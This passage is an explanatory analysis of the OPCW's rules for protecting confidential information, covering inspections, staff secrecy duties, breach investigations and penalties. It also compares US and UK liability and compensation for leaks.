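4. The Council or the Conference decides whether the recipient has a clear need to know and whether the release meets the needs of the Convention.
5. The Director-General confirms that the recipient can protect the information and agrees handling rules with it.

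The release can come with conditions, such as requiring the recipient to return or destroy the papers after a fixed time, or to view them only on a screen during a meeting. The Council and the Conference do not need to vote if the State Party that the information concerns has requested or agreed to the release.

The rules are less clear about what happens when that State Party refuses. Suppose the Council wants to show the Security Council evidence that a government has kept chemical weapons, and the government withholds its consent. The Policy requires the Director-General to obtain consent, but it also forbids a State Party from using a refusal to avoid its obligations under the Convention. The Annex requires only that a release strictly conform to the needs of the Convention. The sensible reading is that the Council could proceed, because otherwise the accused government would control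 the evidence. But the Policy does not say this explicitly, and the government would argue the opposite.

### During an inspection

Inspectors see the most sensitive information, so the OPCW's duty to ask for no more than it needs matters most on site. The host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. It may also propose protective measures at any stage. Inspectors must consider these proposals but need not accept them all. They must, however, respect a refusal of access consistent with the host's rights and obligations.

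If a plant has a facility agreement, the two sides will have settled much of this beforehand. The agreement must cover access, records, samples, the use of instruments, how much inspectors may do in each area, and how the site stores confidential papers. Before and during the visit, the team and the host also establish what each inspector may see. Need to know therefore applies within the team, so an inspector who checks the reactors is not automatically allowed to read the sales ledger.

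Materials useful only for inspecting one plant, such as photographs and site plans, can stay there in locked storage, where inspectors consult them during visits. This is perhaps the strongest safeguard in the system, because the OPCW cannot leak documents it does not hold. The disadvantage is that the host keeps the evidence between visits. A dishonest host could replace a plan with an altered one, and a new team might notice only by comparing it with the actual pipes and tanks. Storage at the plant should meet the Secretariat's minimum standards, but only "to the extent practicable".

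Inspectors may not record unrelated secrets, but they can do so by accident, for example if a photograph of a valve also shows a formula on a whiteboard. The team may not share such material even among its own members, and must return it to the host or destroy it under the host's supervision. The host receives a list and copies of the material the team has gathered, so it can check what is leaving the site. Anything missing from them counts as irrelevant, and the team must handle it in the same way.

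Traces on equipment and clothing are harder to list. The Policy offers several measures, which run roughly from the cheapest to the most drastic:

- cleaning the equipment more thoroughly;
- changing clothes before or after a particular task;
- leaving personal belongings outside a particular area;
- sending the equipment to the Secretariat under joint seal for decontamination, which a representative of the host may supervise;
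- leaving detachable parts that carry unrelated secrets at the site;
- leaving the whole piece of equipment at the site, once the two sides have explored every other possibility.

The OPCW loses an instrument when equipment is left behind, and a host could threaten this to make inspections expensive. The Policy therefore forbids abuse of these measures. They must respect the legal immunity that the Convention gives to the team's samples and approved equipment, and they may not impede or delay verification. A host would break these rules if it demanded to keep an analyser when thorough cleaning would have removed the traces.

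In a challenge inspection, an observer from the accusing government whom the host admits may also see confidential information, and must follow the same handling rules. The accusing government is fully responsible for the observer's conduct and must make sure that its law penalizes the observer much as it would its own officials. A host that doubts its accuser would punish a leak may prefer to show the observer as little as possible.

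### The duty to show compliance

All these protections apply only if the host still demonstrates that it complies with the Convention. Suppose a plant manager refuses to open a room because it contains a secret catalyst, while the inspectors suspect that it contains an undeclared reactor. The host may keep the catalyst hidden, but it then has to resolve the suspicion another way, for instance by covering the shelves and letting one inspector look in from the doorway, or by showing records of what the company has bought for the room.

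If the host offers nothing, inspectors cannot force their way in, and the consequences are political. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, the final report on a challenge inspection, which goes to all States Parties, must assess how much access and cooperation the host provided. A government that refused would have to explain itself to the Executive Council. This remedy is weaker than a search warrant, but if a government has given an innocent explanation for a locked room, it has a strong reason to find some way to support it.

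### How well the controls work

The Policy assigns auditing of these controls to the OPCW's Office of Internal Oversight and keeps it separate from the units that run them. The OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2020) covers two directly relevant audits from 2019.

One audit examined who could log on to the Security Critical Network, which holds confidential information, and how well the Secretariat recorded and monitored their access. It covered January 2018 to June 2019 and produced nine main recommendations, four of which the auditors rated critical. The other examined how an Inspectorate unit that deals with the destruction of chemical weapons created, stored and transferred confidential information in 2018 and 2019. It produced six recommendations, one of them critical. At the end of 2019, three of the four critical recommendations on the network and the one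 on the inspection unit were still open.

The public report does not include what the auditors found in either case, although it describes their recommendations on software licences and business travel in some detail. Publishing a weakness in a classified network would help an intruder, but withholding the findings means outsiders know the auditors found important problems with the access controls and cannot judge how serious they were. The open recommendations are not strong evidence of neglect, since the periods under review had ended only months before, or in the same month.

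The Secretariat tightened some procedures around this time. In January 2020 it issued a standard procedure for creating, extending and deleting user accounts. It also made two-person approval a formal practice for each new account on the Secure Information Exchange System, through which governments send classified files. These changes suggest account management had been less uniform before, although the report does not link them to the network audit.

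The number of confidentiality audits is a poor guide to how often anyone tests the controls. For 2022, OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2023) lists two audits under the heading of information systems and confidentiality. One covered the part of the administrative software that handles staff from hiring to departure, and the other covered the recruitment and promotion of inspectors. Both may affect security indirectly, but neither was mainly about who could open a confidential file. The office had eight posts in total. By the end of 2022, the Secretariat had implemented 66 per cent of the audit and evaluation recommendations made on all subjects over the previous five years, compared with 57 per cent at the end of 2019.

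Performance figures in OPCW (2025) are more worrying. The Office of Confidentiality and Security counted 14 confidentiality incidents that became breaches in 2022, within its target of no more than 15. It counted 26 in 2023, against the same target, and 23 in 2024, against a target of 14. In both 2023 and 2024, 4 per cent of these breaches, or about one a year, were in the highest-impact group, for which the target was zero.

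Better reporting could account for part of the rise. The figures also do not distinguish between a staff member opening the wrong file and a document being misplaced. Governments caused some of the incidents by sending confidential information to the Secretariat insecurely. The OPCW reported fewer incidents of this kind in 2024 and credited the training it had given to National Authorities.

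## Staff secrecy duties, investigations and punishment

Access controls cannot stop an authorised reader from talking. The Confidentiality Annex therefore gives everyone who works for the Secretariat personal duties of secrecy, and makes the Director-General responsible for investigating and punishing people who break them.

### What staff owe

The main secrecy duty is in paragraph 7 of the Confidentiality Annex, which bars the Director-General, inspectors and all other staff from disclosing confidential information from their work to any unauthorised person, even after they leave. They also may not give anyone outside the Secretariat information gained through their activities relating to a State Party. This wider ban does not mention confidentiality, so an inspector would break it by telling a journalist that a plant was badly run. Since the Annex elsewhere requires staff to send one country's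 declaration to another, the ban presumably covers only communication outside their official tasks.

The OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules*, which set the terms of employment, bar staff from passing on any non-public information they know through their position, unless the Director-General authorises it for their work. Staff may never use such information for private advantage, and they need written approval to publish anything based on it, even after they retire.

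Other rules deal with carelessness and temptation:

- Inspectors may request only what their mandate requires, and may not make notes of unrelated facts that they learn by chance.
- Staff must promptly tell the Director-General if a government or other outsider tries to make them break their duty of loyalty.
- Staff need approval before they accept a gift, favour or payment from any outside source.
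- Staff must disclose a financial interest in any company they deal with officially.

The disclosure rule does not count shares as a financial interest unless they give the holder substantial control, so an inspector could probably own stock in a plant's main competitor without declaring it. A lower threshold would be easy to justify, because the organisation's staff see production figures before investors do.

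The Secretariat must run a continuing training programme and remind staff of the penalties for improper disclosure. Staff who handle confidential material should receive additional training when a reorganisation affects them, preferably within three months.

Each person's record of protecting information also counts in performance appraisals. Under the Staff Rules, regular pay increments depend on supervisors judging performance and conduct satisfactory, so someone with a poor record could lose pay without facing a disciplinary case. This gives staff a reason to be careful, but also a reason not to report a misplaced document. Supervisors could offset the second effect by giving credit for prompt reporting, although the rules do not require them to.

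### An open-ended duty and a five-year contract

Paragraph 9 of the Annex requires every staff member to sign an individual secrecy agreement covering their employment and the five years after it ends. The non-disclosure duty in paragraph 7 has no end date. Someone who left the OPCW in 2020 was no longer bound by the agreement after 2025, but still may not disclose confidential information they learned there.

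Paragraph 7 forbids disclosure "even after termination" and sets no time limit, and the Staff Regulations repeat those words, so the drafters probably did not mean secrecy to lapse after five years. The agreement's more likely purpose is to give the OPCW a document it can use against an individual. A treaty mainly binds governments, and whether a court would apply paragraph 7 directly to a retired chemist depends on the country. A signed contract is easier to rely on in court. The Policy expects the Director-General to review the agreement for use in legal action when considering whether to waive a staff member's immunity after a serious breach.

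After five years, the duty of secrecy remains, but one of the main ways of enforcing it is no longer available. The Policy sets no time limit on the internal penalties that the Director-General can impose on former staff, but these are mild. Criminal law may provide another way to enforce the duty in some countries.

How much this matters depends on how quickly a secret loses its value. Five years may be enough for a price list, but not for a catalyst recipe that a company expects to use for decades or the layout of a military depot that is still in service. The period is also poorly matched to the classification rules, which keep information classified indefinitely unless the government that supplied it chooses otherwise. In the pesticide example, if an inspector left soon after the visit, the secrecy agreement would expire several years before the production figure's ten-year classification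 did, and the process flow diagram would remain HIGHLY PROTECTED indefinitely.

A simple fix would be to make each secrecy agreement last as long as the information stays classified. Since the Annex itself specifies five years, States Parties would probably want to amend it before requiring more, and amending the Annex is much harder than changing the Policy.

### Breach and violation

The OPCW's Policy distinguishes two kinds of failure, one of which is a breach of confidentiality. This includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, government or private body, regardless of intent or harm. The definition refers to "OPCW information" rather than confidential information, so it seems to cover unauthorised disclosure of unclassified documents too.

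A violation occurs when someone fails to follow the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of unauthorised disclosure, even if no disclosure happens. An inspector who leaves a classified report on a train has committed a violation. If another passenger reads the report, there has also been a breach. According to the Policy, violations and breaches overlap considerably, and the same investigation procedure covers both.

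Keeping the terms separate makes proof easier. Investigators may never learn whether anyone read the report, but they can establish that the inspector left it on the train. The Director-General can punish the carelessness without showing that confidential information was disclosed.

Small lapses that create no clear risk fall outside both definitions. They can still have consequences, because the Staff Rules let the Director-General treat a failure to follow an administrative directive as unsatisfactory conduct. A lost document always counts as a possible breach, and the Secretariat must start the breach procedures even if it only suspects the loss.

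### From allegation to report

If a State Party alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. The allegation should be in writing and, as far as possible, identify the information, the time and place of the leak, and the damage. Without an allegation, the Director-General must investigate once there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, which the Policy defines as a reasonable belief based on facts that someone can state. Anyone can supply those facts, so a company could write to the OPCW itself, but only an allegation from a government removes the Director-General's discretion over whether to investigate.

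The Director-General must immediately notify, in writing, the governments and any staff involved in the suspected leak. This is fair to the suspect, but it warns them before investigators have collected much evidence. Formal interim measures, such as suspension, become available only later. Until then, the Director-General can probably close the relevant files to the suspect under the ordinary power to review who needs access.

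The investigation starts with a preliminary review of the circumstances and any evidence to decide whether there is a prima facie case. Under the Policy, a prima facie case exists if the evidence behind an allegation, assuming it is true, would allow a reasonable person to find a violation. If there is no such case, the Director-General can consult the government that complained or close the matter and report that finding.

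The prima facie test matters most when a government has complained, because an allegation can start an investigation without any minimum of evidence. It adds little when the Director-General acts without a complaint, because anyone who already has a reasonable belief in a violation, based on facts, will usually have a prima facie case as well.

Once there is a prima facie case that affects a State Party's interests, the Director-General must tell the Executive Council that an investigation is in progress. The Council may ask for specifics but can receive them only if that State Party consents.

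The Director-General personally directs the investigation and may appoint a senior staff member to carry it out. Investigators can examine records inside the OPCW, interview staff confidentially, and consult governments and any industry representatives those governments nominate. They can also ask a government how it has handled information it received. Staff must provide any relevant facts about their professional responsibilities, but investigators may not use coercion. Governments must cooperate "to the extent possible". The procedure does not let the OPCW search a house, open a private email account or question a company's employees against their will, so an investigation that leads outside the headquarters depends on national authorities.

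During the investigation, the Director-General can remove a suspected staff member from certain functions, deny access to certain information, or suspend the person if the case appears serious. Under the Staff Rules, a suspension should normally last no more than three months, and the staff member keeps receiving pay except in exceptional circumstances. Suspension does not count as a disciplinary measure. Anyone suspended without pay receives the lost salary afterwards, unless the investigation ends in summary dismissal.

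An investigation has no fixed deadline. If it is still running three months after the decision to start it, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone who will receive the full final report, except the suspects. The progress report must explain the steps taken and the reasons for the delay. If the obstacles then prove too hard to overcome, the Director-General may close the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case.

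The final report has two versions. The full version contains the detailed facts and goes only to those directly involved, including any implicated staff member and the government that complained. The other version omits confidential material and private details about staff that are irrelevant to the case. Any State Party can request it, and the Director-General summarises it in the annual confidentiality report to the Conference. Both versions should propose improvements to the rules where possible. If the investigation establishes that nothing went wrong, the report should exonerate the accused.

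If there was a breach, the report must assess its severity using four factors:

- whether the person acted deliberately, by accident or through negligence;
- whether the breach violated the Policy, a directive or a specific agreement, such as a secrecy agreement or facility agreement;
- how much actual or potential damage it caused to anyone concerned;
- how much private advantage anyone gained from it.

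The Policy does not rank these factors. Violation of an obligation is probably the least useful for telling cases apart, since almost any unauthorised disclosure by a staff member breaks one. Intention and damage can conflict. An inspector who accidentally emails a customer list to a rival firm may do far more harm than one who deliberately shows a friend a harmless inspection plan. The Policy requires the Director-General to weigh the severity of the breach and the person's individual responsibility when choosing a punishment, which suggests that the careless inspector should not automatically receive the heavier penalty.

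### Penalties and appeals for serving staff

The Staff Rules list these disciplinary measures, any of which the Director-General can combine:

- written censure;
- loss of one or more pay steps;
- a delay before the next pay increment;
- suspension without pay;
- demotion;
- termination, with or without notice or compensation.

A supervisor's reprimand does not count as a disciplinary measure. The Director-General can also summarily dismiss a staff member for serious misconduct, without termination indemnity. Under the Rules, a serious breach of the Policy is serious misconduct, but the Director-General decides which breaches are serious. The disciplinary measures do not include fines, and the OPCW cannot imprison staff. A staff member could be imprisoned only if the Director-General waived their immunity and a national court took the case.

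The Policy's procedures also cover consultants and other contracted personnel, but the Staff Regulations apply only to people with a letter of appointment. The OPCW can investigate a consultant who leaks but cannot demote them, so any sanction would have to come from their contract.

Before disciplinary proceedings begin, the staff member must receive notice of the allegations and a reasonable chance to respond. A current or former colleague, or someone from the United Nations system, may help with the defence. The case then normally goes to the Joint Disciplinary Committee, which tries to advise the Director-General within four weeks, usually based on written statements. The committee has three members: a chair whom the Director-General picks from a list drawn up by a joint staff-management board, one member appointed by the Director-General, and one elected by the staff.

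Summary dismissal can happen without this step. The dismissed person has two months to ask the Committee to review the decision, but remains dismissed in the meantime.

A staff member can appeal a disciplinary measure to the Appeals Council within two months. The Council has the same mix of members as the Committee, and it too only advises the Director-General. A staff member who believes that immediate enforcement would cause irreparable injury can ask the Council to recommend a delay. The Director-General decides whether to accept that recommendation, and the staff member cannot appeal that decision.

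Staff can also take complaints to a court outside the OPCW, the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* concerned a complaint that José Bustani, a former Director-General, filed against the OPCW in July 2002. He was challenging the Conference's decision to remove him before his contract ended, and the case did not involve confidentiality. According to *Casenote*, a commentary on the case, the judges purported to set that decision aside. If the tribunal was willing to overrule the OPCW's highest body, it should also be able to overrule a disciplinary decision by the Director-General. The process is slow. Written arguments in Bustani's case ran until the end of March 2003, more than eight months after he filed.

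### Former staff and the 2017 changes

Most of the listed penalties, such as demotion or a delayed pay rise, cannot be applied to someone who has already left the OPCW. The February 2006 version of the Policy, which incorporated amendments from November 2005, allowed the Director-General to apply "whatever measures may still be applied" under the Staff Regulations and Rules, possibly including the loss of financial entitlements. In practice, that left censure and the loss of any money the OPCW still owed the person.

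The version of 30 November 2017 lists three penalties for former staff: written censure, a bar on future employment at the OPCW, and the loss of financial or other entitlements. The Director-General can impose any of them without consulting the Joint Disciplinary Committee. The list dates from November 2017, since the only new changes in that version are those the Conference approved that month. The Conference also issued a revised text of the Staff Regulations on 30 November (OPCW, 2017). The new rules were less than two years old when documents from the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, leaked in 2019.

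The 2017 revision also changed how investigations work:

| Point | 2006 version | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff | Measures still available under the Staff Rules | Censure, bar on re-employment, loss of entitlements; no need to consult the Committee |
| Threshold tests | "Sufficient indication" and "prima facie case" left undefined | Both defined |
| Interim measures | Loss of functions or access, temporary suspension | The same, plus suspension of salary and benefits |
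| Progress report at three months | Goes to everyone who will receive the final report | Suspects no longer receive it |
| Initial notice of an investigation | Immediate | Immediate and in writing, and extended to contracted personnel |

Most of these changes strengthened the Director-General's position against suspects, but the definitions also help suspects by giving them a standard to cite in an appeal.

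The penalties for former staff remain weak. Censure matters only to people who care about their reputation with the OPCW, and the bar on re-employment only to those who want to return. Losing entitlements could hurt more, but the Policy's example is the Provident Fund, the OPCW's own retirement savings scheme. The current Staff Rules mention that fund only among transitional measures, and instead provide for staff to join the United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund. A different body runs the United Nations fund, so the Director-General probably cannot take away a pension from it. This penalty will lose much of its force as older staff collect their savings.

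Former staff also have less procedural protection than serving staff. The Policy expressly allows serving staff to appeal against disciplinary measures, but its rules on former staff do not mention appeals. The tribunal may well be open to former staff, however, since Bustani had already left office when he filed his complaint.

### An inspector and a competitor

Suppose the imaginary pesticide plant's government let the inspectors take a copy of the process flow diagram to The Hague. Some months later, a rival company abroad changes its process, and the plant's owner notices that the new temperatures and volumes match those on the diagram. The owner suspects one of the inspectors and persuades the government to complain. The days below are invented, but the steps follow the rules.

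| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The government sends the Director-General a written allegation, identifying the diagram and the likely damage. |
| 2 | The Director-General opens an investigation, notifies the government and the inspector in writing, and closes the plant's files to the inspector. |
| 16 | The preliminary review finds that the inspector opened the diagram twice after finishing work on the case. The Director-General concludes that there is a prima facie case. |
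| 17 | The Director-General notifies the Executive Council, suspends the inspector with pay and informs the complaining government. A registered letter gives the inspector the reasons and any available recourse. |
| 17–92 | Investigators interview the inspection team, consult the plant's owner as the government's nominee, and ask the rival's government for help. |
| 93 | Three months after the decision to investigate, a progress report goes to the complaining government but not to the inspector. |
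| 130 | The final report finds that the inspector sold the data. |
| 131 | The Director-General dismisses the inspector summarily. |
| About 192 | The inspector's time to request a review by the Joint Disciplinary Committee runs out. |

The suspension would reach its normal limit of three months around day 108, three weeks before the report is ready. The Director-General would have to either extend it as an exception or let the inspector return to work without access to sensitive files.

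Proving the sale is the hardest part. The access log shows that the inspector had an opportunity, but the rival might have obtained the data from a former plant engineer. Stronger evidence, such as a payment or a message, would probably be in the rival's offices or the inspector's bank account, which the OPCW cannot inspect. If the rival's government reports that it found nothing, the investigation may stall.

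Without proof of a leak, the Director-General could still find a violation rather than a breach, on the ground that the inspector opened a HIGHLY PROTECTED file without a work-related reason and created a clear risk of disclosure. This finding would support a lesser penalty, such as demotion, but it would fail if the inspector had a legitimate reason for opening the file. The Policy provides for exoneration when the investigation determines that no breach or violation occurred, but not when the case remains unproven, so an innocent inspector could be neither punished nor cleared.

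If the plant had instead kept the diagram in its own safe, as the rules prefer, there would be no log in The Hague. Investigators would have to rely on the site's access arrangements and the memories of the host's staff. Keeping documents at the plant makes leaks less likely but can make them harder to trace.

If the inspector resigned and left before the report appeared, the findings could be identical, but the strongest internal penalties would be the loss of any remaining entitlements and a ban on working for the OPCW again. Someone who had sold process data for a large sum might consider the sale worth those penalties.

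### One person in charge of everything

The Director-General sets up and supervises the confidentiality system and makes the final decision on who needs to know what. The Director-General also judges whether there are grounds for an investigation, directs it, writes the report, decides how serious the breach was and chooses the punishment. Critics can fairly object that this puts the Director-General in charge of investigating failures for which the Director-General is responsible.

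The main danger is that an investigation could put too much blame on an individual and too little on the Secretariat. A report that blames a dishonest inspector is less embarrassing than one that finds the Secretariat gave hundreds of people access to files they did not need. The Policy also lets the Director-General choose any senior staff member to investigate, and does not exclude the Office of Confidentiality and Security, which runs the controls that may have failed. A Director-General ignoring a leak is a smaller danger, because a government's complaint makes an investigation compulsory.

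The OPCW has separate internal auditors, who made four critical recommendations about the classified network after their 2019 audit. But the Policy also makes the Director-General responsible for supervising the auditing, and audits examine how the system works in general and do not reassess particular leaks.

Staff appeals protect the accused more than anyone else. The Director-General appoints two of the three members of both advisory bodies and can reject their advice, although the chair must come from a list that staff helped to draw up. The outside tribunal is a much stronger check. It could help an inspector whom the Director-General had made a scapegoat, but not a company whose complaint led to a weak investigation, because it hears employment disputes.

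A dissatisfied government can ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider a case after reasonable attempts at consultation have failed. Because the Commission's members are independent of the Secretariat, this is the best answer to the criticism when a leak has harmed a State Party. However, the Commission's recommendations do not bind the parties, and if a leak harmed only the OPCW or one of its employees, there would be no aggrieved government to bring the case.

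Keeping the powers together also has good reasons behind it. Every extra body that examines a leak has to see at least some of the leaked information. Someone must also be able to cut off a suspect's access within hours, and the heads of international organisations normally have disciplinary authority over their staff. Governments know whom to hold responsible if the system fails, and the Director-General must report to the Conference on breaches every year.

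These reasons are convincing in an ordinary case, such as that of the inspector and the competitor, where the complaining government sees the full report and can challenge it. They are much less convincing when the suspect is the Director-General or the Office of Confidentiality and Security, which runs the controls. Paragraph 7 of the Annex binds the Director-General to secrecy like everyone else, but the Policy has no separate procedure for allegations against the Director-General and, read literally, would have the Director-General direct the investigation. States Parties could fix this without changing the Annex's general rules on secrecy, for example by having the Executive Council appoint an outside investigator whenever an allegation concerns the Director-General or that office.

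## Courts, liability and compensation after a leak

The Director-General can dismiss an inspector who sells a company's trade secret, but the company cannot recover its loss from the OPCW. Under paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex, the Organisation "shall not be held liable" for any breach of confidentiality by members of the Secretariat. The paragraph makes no exception for deliberate leaks, large losses or bad management, such as giving fifty people access to a file that only two needed.

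The Annex's liability exemption protects the Organisation but not the inspector, a government whose officials leak, or a rival firm that buys the secret. Nothing in the Annex exempts the outside laboratories that analyse samples, so a company could try to sue one for a leak under the law of the country where the laboratory operates. Suing the OPCW over the laboratory's leak would be harder, because Article VIII of the Convention separately gives the Organisation the immunities it needs for its work.

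### When an inspector can lose immunity

Inspectors need legal protection because a government that disliked their findings could otherwise arrest them. In Britain, the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* gives them many of the immunities that diplomats have while they are in the country for an inspection or passing through to or from one. The police cannot arrest them, and the courts cannot try them or, in most cases, hear claims against them.

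Paragraph 20 of the Annex allows the Director-General to waive immunity from jurisdiction "in cases of serious breaches". The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality also requires that the investigation has established individual responsibility and that somebody has suffered damage. Even then, the Director-General may refuse. A waiver can cover former staff, who may keep immunity for what they did while employed.

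The damage condition lets some serious misconduct go unprosecuted. If colleagues caught an inspector trying to sell the pesticide plant's process flow diagram to a competitor, the plant might have lost nothing, and the inspector would then keep immunity under the Policy. The responsibility condition is easier to defend. Without it, a government could demand that the Director-General hand over a whole inspection team because one unidentified member had leaked information.

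The Staff Regulations and Rules let staff appeal against a waiver of their immunity. The Policy gives the injured company no equivalent right if the Director-General refuses to waive it. The company's government could still go to the Confidentiality Commission, whose recommendations are not binding.

It is also unclear how much a waiver would help a company seeking compensation. The Annex refers to immunity from jurisdiction, which would normally cover civil claims, while the Policy refers to "immunity from prosecution". A Director-General could therefore allow a criminal trial but leave the inspector immune from a claim for damages. The company might also have no right to sue under the inspector's secrecy agreement, which is with the Secretariat. Even if a claim succeeded, few inspectors could pay what a valuable industrial process is worth.

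The United States has tried to limit the Director-General's discretion by threatening to withhold funding from the OPCW. In its conditions for ratifying the Convention, the U.S. Senate (1997) required the President to notify Congress within 30 days of receiving persuasive information that an OPCW employee had wilfully disclosed an American company's secrets and caused a loss. The President then has 270 days to certify that the Director-General has waived the employee's immunity. Otherwise the United States must withhold half of each annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget until the immunity is waived or the President certifies that the matter has been resolved to the injured party's satisfaction. The same penalty applies if the President cannot certify within that period that the Confidentiality Commission has been set up to consider a breach involving both a State Party and the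 OPCW.

This gives an American company more influence than the Annex does, but the deadline is tight because the investigation has to finish first and the employee may then appeal. A Director-General could lose a large part of the budget for respecting an employee's right to a hearing. President Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, agreed to implement the Senate's 28 conditions without giving up his constitutional authority over diplomacy, which may leave a president some room to negotiate.

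### Finding a court and an offence

Even after a waiver of immunity, a trial requires a country whose courts have jurisdiction and whose law makes the leak a crime. Suppose the inspector is a Brazilian who copied the diagram in The Hague and sold it in Singapore, and the plant is in Canada. All four countries have some connection with the case, but each might have a reason not to prosecute. For example, its law might apply only to leaks by its own officials, or only to acts on its own territory.

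The Policy presumes that some national jurisdiction will apply. If the Director-General or an affected State Party asks, proceedings "should be instituted" in a country with jurisdiction, and governments should pass whatever laws this requires. But each government decides case by case whether its law applies. The Policy contains no arrangement for a consistent response to serious breaches, though it allows the Conference to consider one. If the suspect lives in a country outside the treaty, the Director-General can ask the Executive Council or the Conference for authority to encourage that country to act.

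The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* makes it a crime for a federal official to wilfully disclose confidential business information obtained under the Convention, knowing that the law prohibits it. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine, and the offender can also forfeit property. A further subsection explicitly applies these provisions to employees of the OPCW's Secretariat.

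Applying them to an inspector could still be difficult. The prohibition covers information that someone has reported to the American government or that the government has otherwise acquired. If an inspector memorised a temperature setting that no American official ever recorded, the defence could argue that the offence did not cover it. The text also mentions former federal employees but not former employees of the Secretariat.

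The British offence is broader in that it applies to anyone. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, nobody may disclose information they obtained under the Act or the Convention about a particular business, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the owner's consent, the purposes of the Convention, criminal investigations, public emergencies and national security. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine.

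The protection lasts only while the business continues. If the imaginary pesticide company closed down, somebody could publish its process without committing this offence, even though the OPCW's copy of the diagram would remain HIGHLY PROTECTED. The section also does not specify whether it covers disclosures made abroad, where an OPCW employee would be most likely to leak.

A waiver takes effect in Britain only when someone delivers a government notice of it to the inspector in person. If the leak comes to light after the inspector has left the country, officials may have to find the inspector abroad before they can rely on the waiver in a British court.

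### Leaks by governments and private persons

A leak may also come from a ministry that holds another country's declaration. If a government or one of its officials breaches the confidentiality duties in Article VII(6) of the Convention and paragraph 4 of the Annex, the Policy allows the OPCW to attribute the breach to the State Party.

The government must then help the Director-General "to the extent possible", explain in full how it handled the information, and take appropriate legal action. The Director-General can also ask the Executive Council to act. This process is weak because the government under suspicion controls most of the evidence and decides whether to prosecute its own official. Other governments can press it politically or take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission.

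The position is similar when a private person or company leaks the secret or profits from it. The government with jurisdiction over them may have to take legal action, but under the Policy each State Party decides which measures are necessary. A government whose industry has gained from the leak has an incentive to decide that few measures are necessary.

Criminal penalties would not compensate the victim. Part IX of the Policy still does not prescribe what a State Party must do about "the provision of compensation in the event of a breach", a question the drafters left open in 1995. It suggests only that governments and the OPCW could develop such responsibilities in bilateral agreements. An injured company therefore depends on the law of whichever country it can sue in.

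### Who can sue in the United States

American companies worried from the start about losing trade secrets, which FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a legal guide for businesses, listed first among their most notable concerns. Congress responded in the 1998 act that implemented the Convention by making the US government liable for harm caused by the inspectors it admits. An inspector's immunity therefore matters much less, because the company can claim against the United States instead.

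The U.S. Code gives a company two ways to sue the U.S. government over a leak. The company can claim that an OPCW employee's action amounted to a taking of its property without just compensation, which the U.S. Constitution forbids. This claim goes to the Court of Federal Claims, or to a district court if it is for $10,000 or less. Or the company can sue in a district court for a tort, a civil wrong such as the misuse of a trade secret. In either case, the government cannot rely on sovereign immunity, the rule that normally prevents people from suing a state without its consent.

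A takings claim would proceed as follows:

1. The company notifies the United States National Authority, which is the State Department, at least a year before filing in the Court of Federal Claims.
2. During that year the National Authority must pursue the diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate, including those in the Convention.
3. If these fail, the company files its claim and must present a prima facie case that an OPCW official or inspector divulged or took its proprietary information without authorisation.
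4. If it succeeds, the government must disprove the claim.

To decide whether the company has a prima facie case, the court considers the value, significance and availability of the information, how far it rests on patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. The last factor would help the owner of the pesticide plant, who noticed a rival adopting the same temperatures and volumes some months after the inspection.

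Moving the burden of proof to the government is a large concession. A company can rarely prove what happened inside the OPCW, and the government is better placed to ask. But the government cannot search the headquarters in The Hague either, so it could lose a case in which nobody leaked anything and the rival developed the process independently. Taxpayers bear the cost of that uncertainty. The shift does not apply to tort claims, where the company still has to prove its case but does not have to wait a year.

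The company's own government thus represents it in The Hague and is the defendant at home. The better the National Authority establishes that an inspector leaked the secret, the stronger the company's claim against the United States. This could make officials less eager to investigate, though they would also need the evidence to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Courts would probably also have to decide which leaks the statute covers. The inspector must have acted "under the color of the Convention", with at least the appearance of authority under it. An inspector who took an unauthorised photograph during a visit would probably meet this test. If the same inspector sold a lawfully obtained diagram a year later, the government could argue that the sale was a private crime, while the company would reply that the inspector got the diagram through the inspection.

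### Recovering the money from those who profited

American policy is to recover whatever the Treasury pays out. If a foreign government directed an inspector who is its national to cause the loss and refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue that government in Washington. The Attorney General can also seek repayment through international tribunals and the courts of the inspector's country.

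Americans and American companies can sue the foreign firm or individual that received or used the leaked property. This may be the most useful remedy when a competitor has bought the secret, because the competitor probably has more money than the inspector. It would be much less useful against a firm with no assets or business in the United States, since the plaintiff would have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

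Sanctions follow once the United States has been held liable:

- The inspector or official responsible, and any foreign person or company that knowingly helped or induced the disclosure, face at least ten years of sanctions. They cannot buy American arms or controlled technology, borrow from American banks or use property under American jurisdiction.
- A country that knowingly helped faces at least five years without American arms sales, most foreign aid or landing rights for its airlines. The President can waive these sanctions to protect national security.
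- The government can suspend either set of sanctions if the offender pays full compensation.

The United States also bars entry to OPCW employees whose wilful leaks made it liable. The ban extends to people who trade in the stolen information, to senior officers and controlling shareholders of firms involved in the disclosure, and to the spouses and minor children of all these people. Excluding a child for a parent's leak is hard to justify and would not compensate the company whose information was leaked.

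### Britain's narrower approach

The British Act contains no comparable right to compensation. It lets a court award money to some people whose equipment or buildings the government has destroyed or altered because they were part of a chemical weapons plant. A minister may, but need not, reimburse expenses connected with an inspection. Neither provision covers the value of a leaked secret, and the section on disclosure creates a crime but gives the victim no claim.

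An injured company would have to rely on ordinary law, such as an action for breach of confidence against the firm that obtained the secret. If a British official leaked the secret, the official could be prosecuted, but the Crown could not. The High Court could only declare the Crown's breach of the Act unlawful.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits a crime by leaking | Federal officials and employees of the Secretariat | Any person |
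| Maximum prison term | Five years | Two years |
| Special right to claim from the government for an inspector's leak | Yes | No |
| Special right to sue a foreign firm that used the secret | Yes | No; ordinary law applies |
| Sanctions on foreign firms and governments | Yes | None in the Act |

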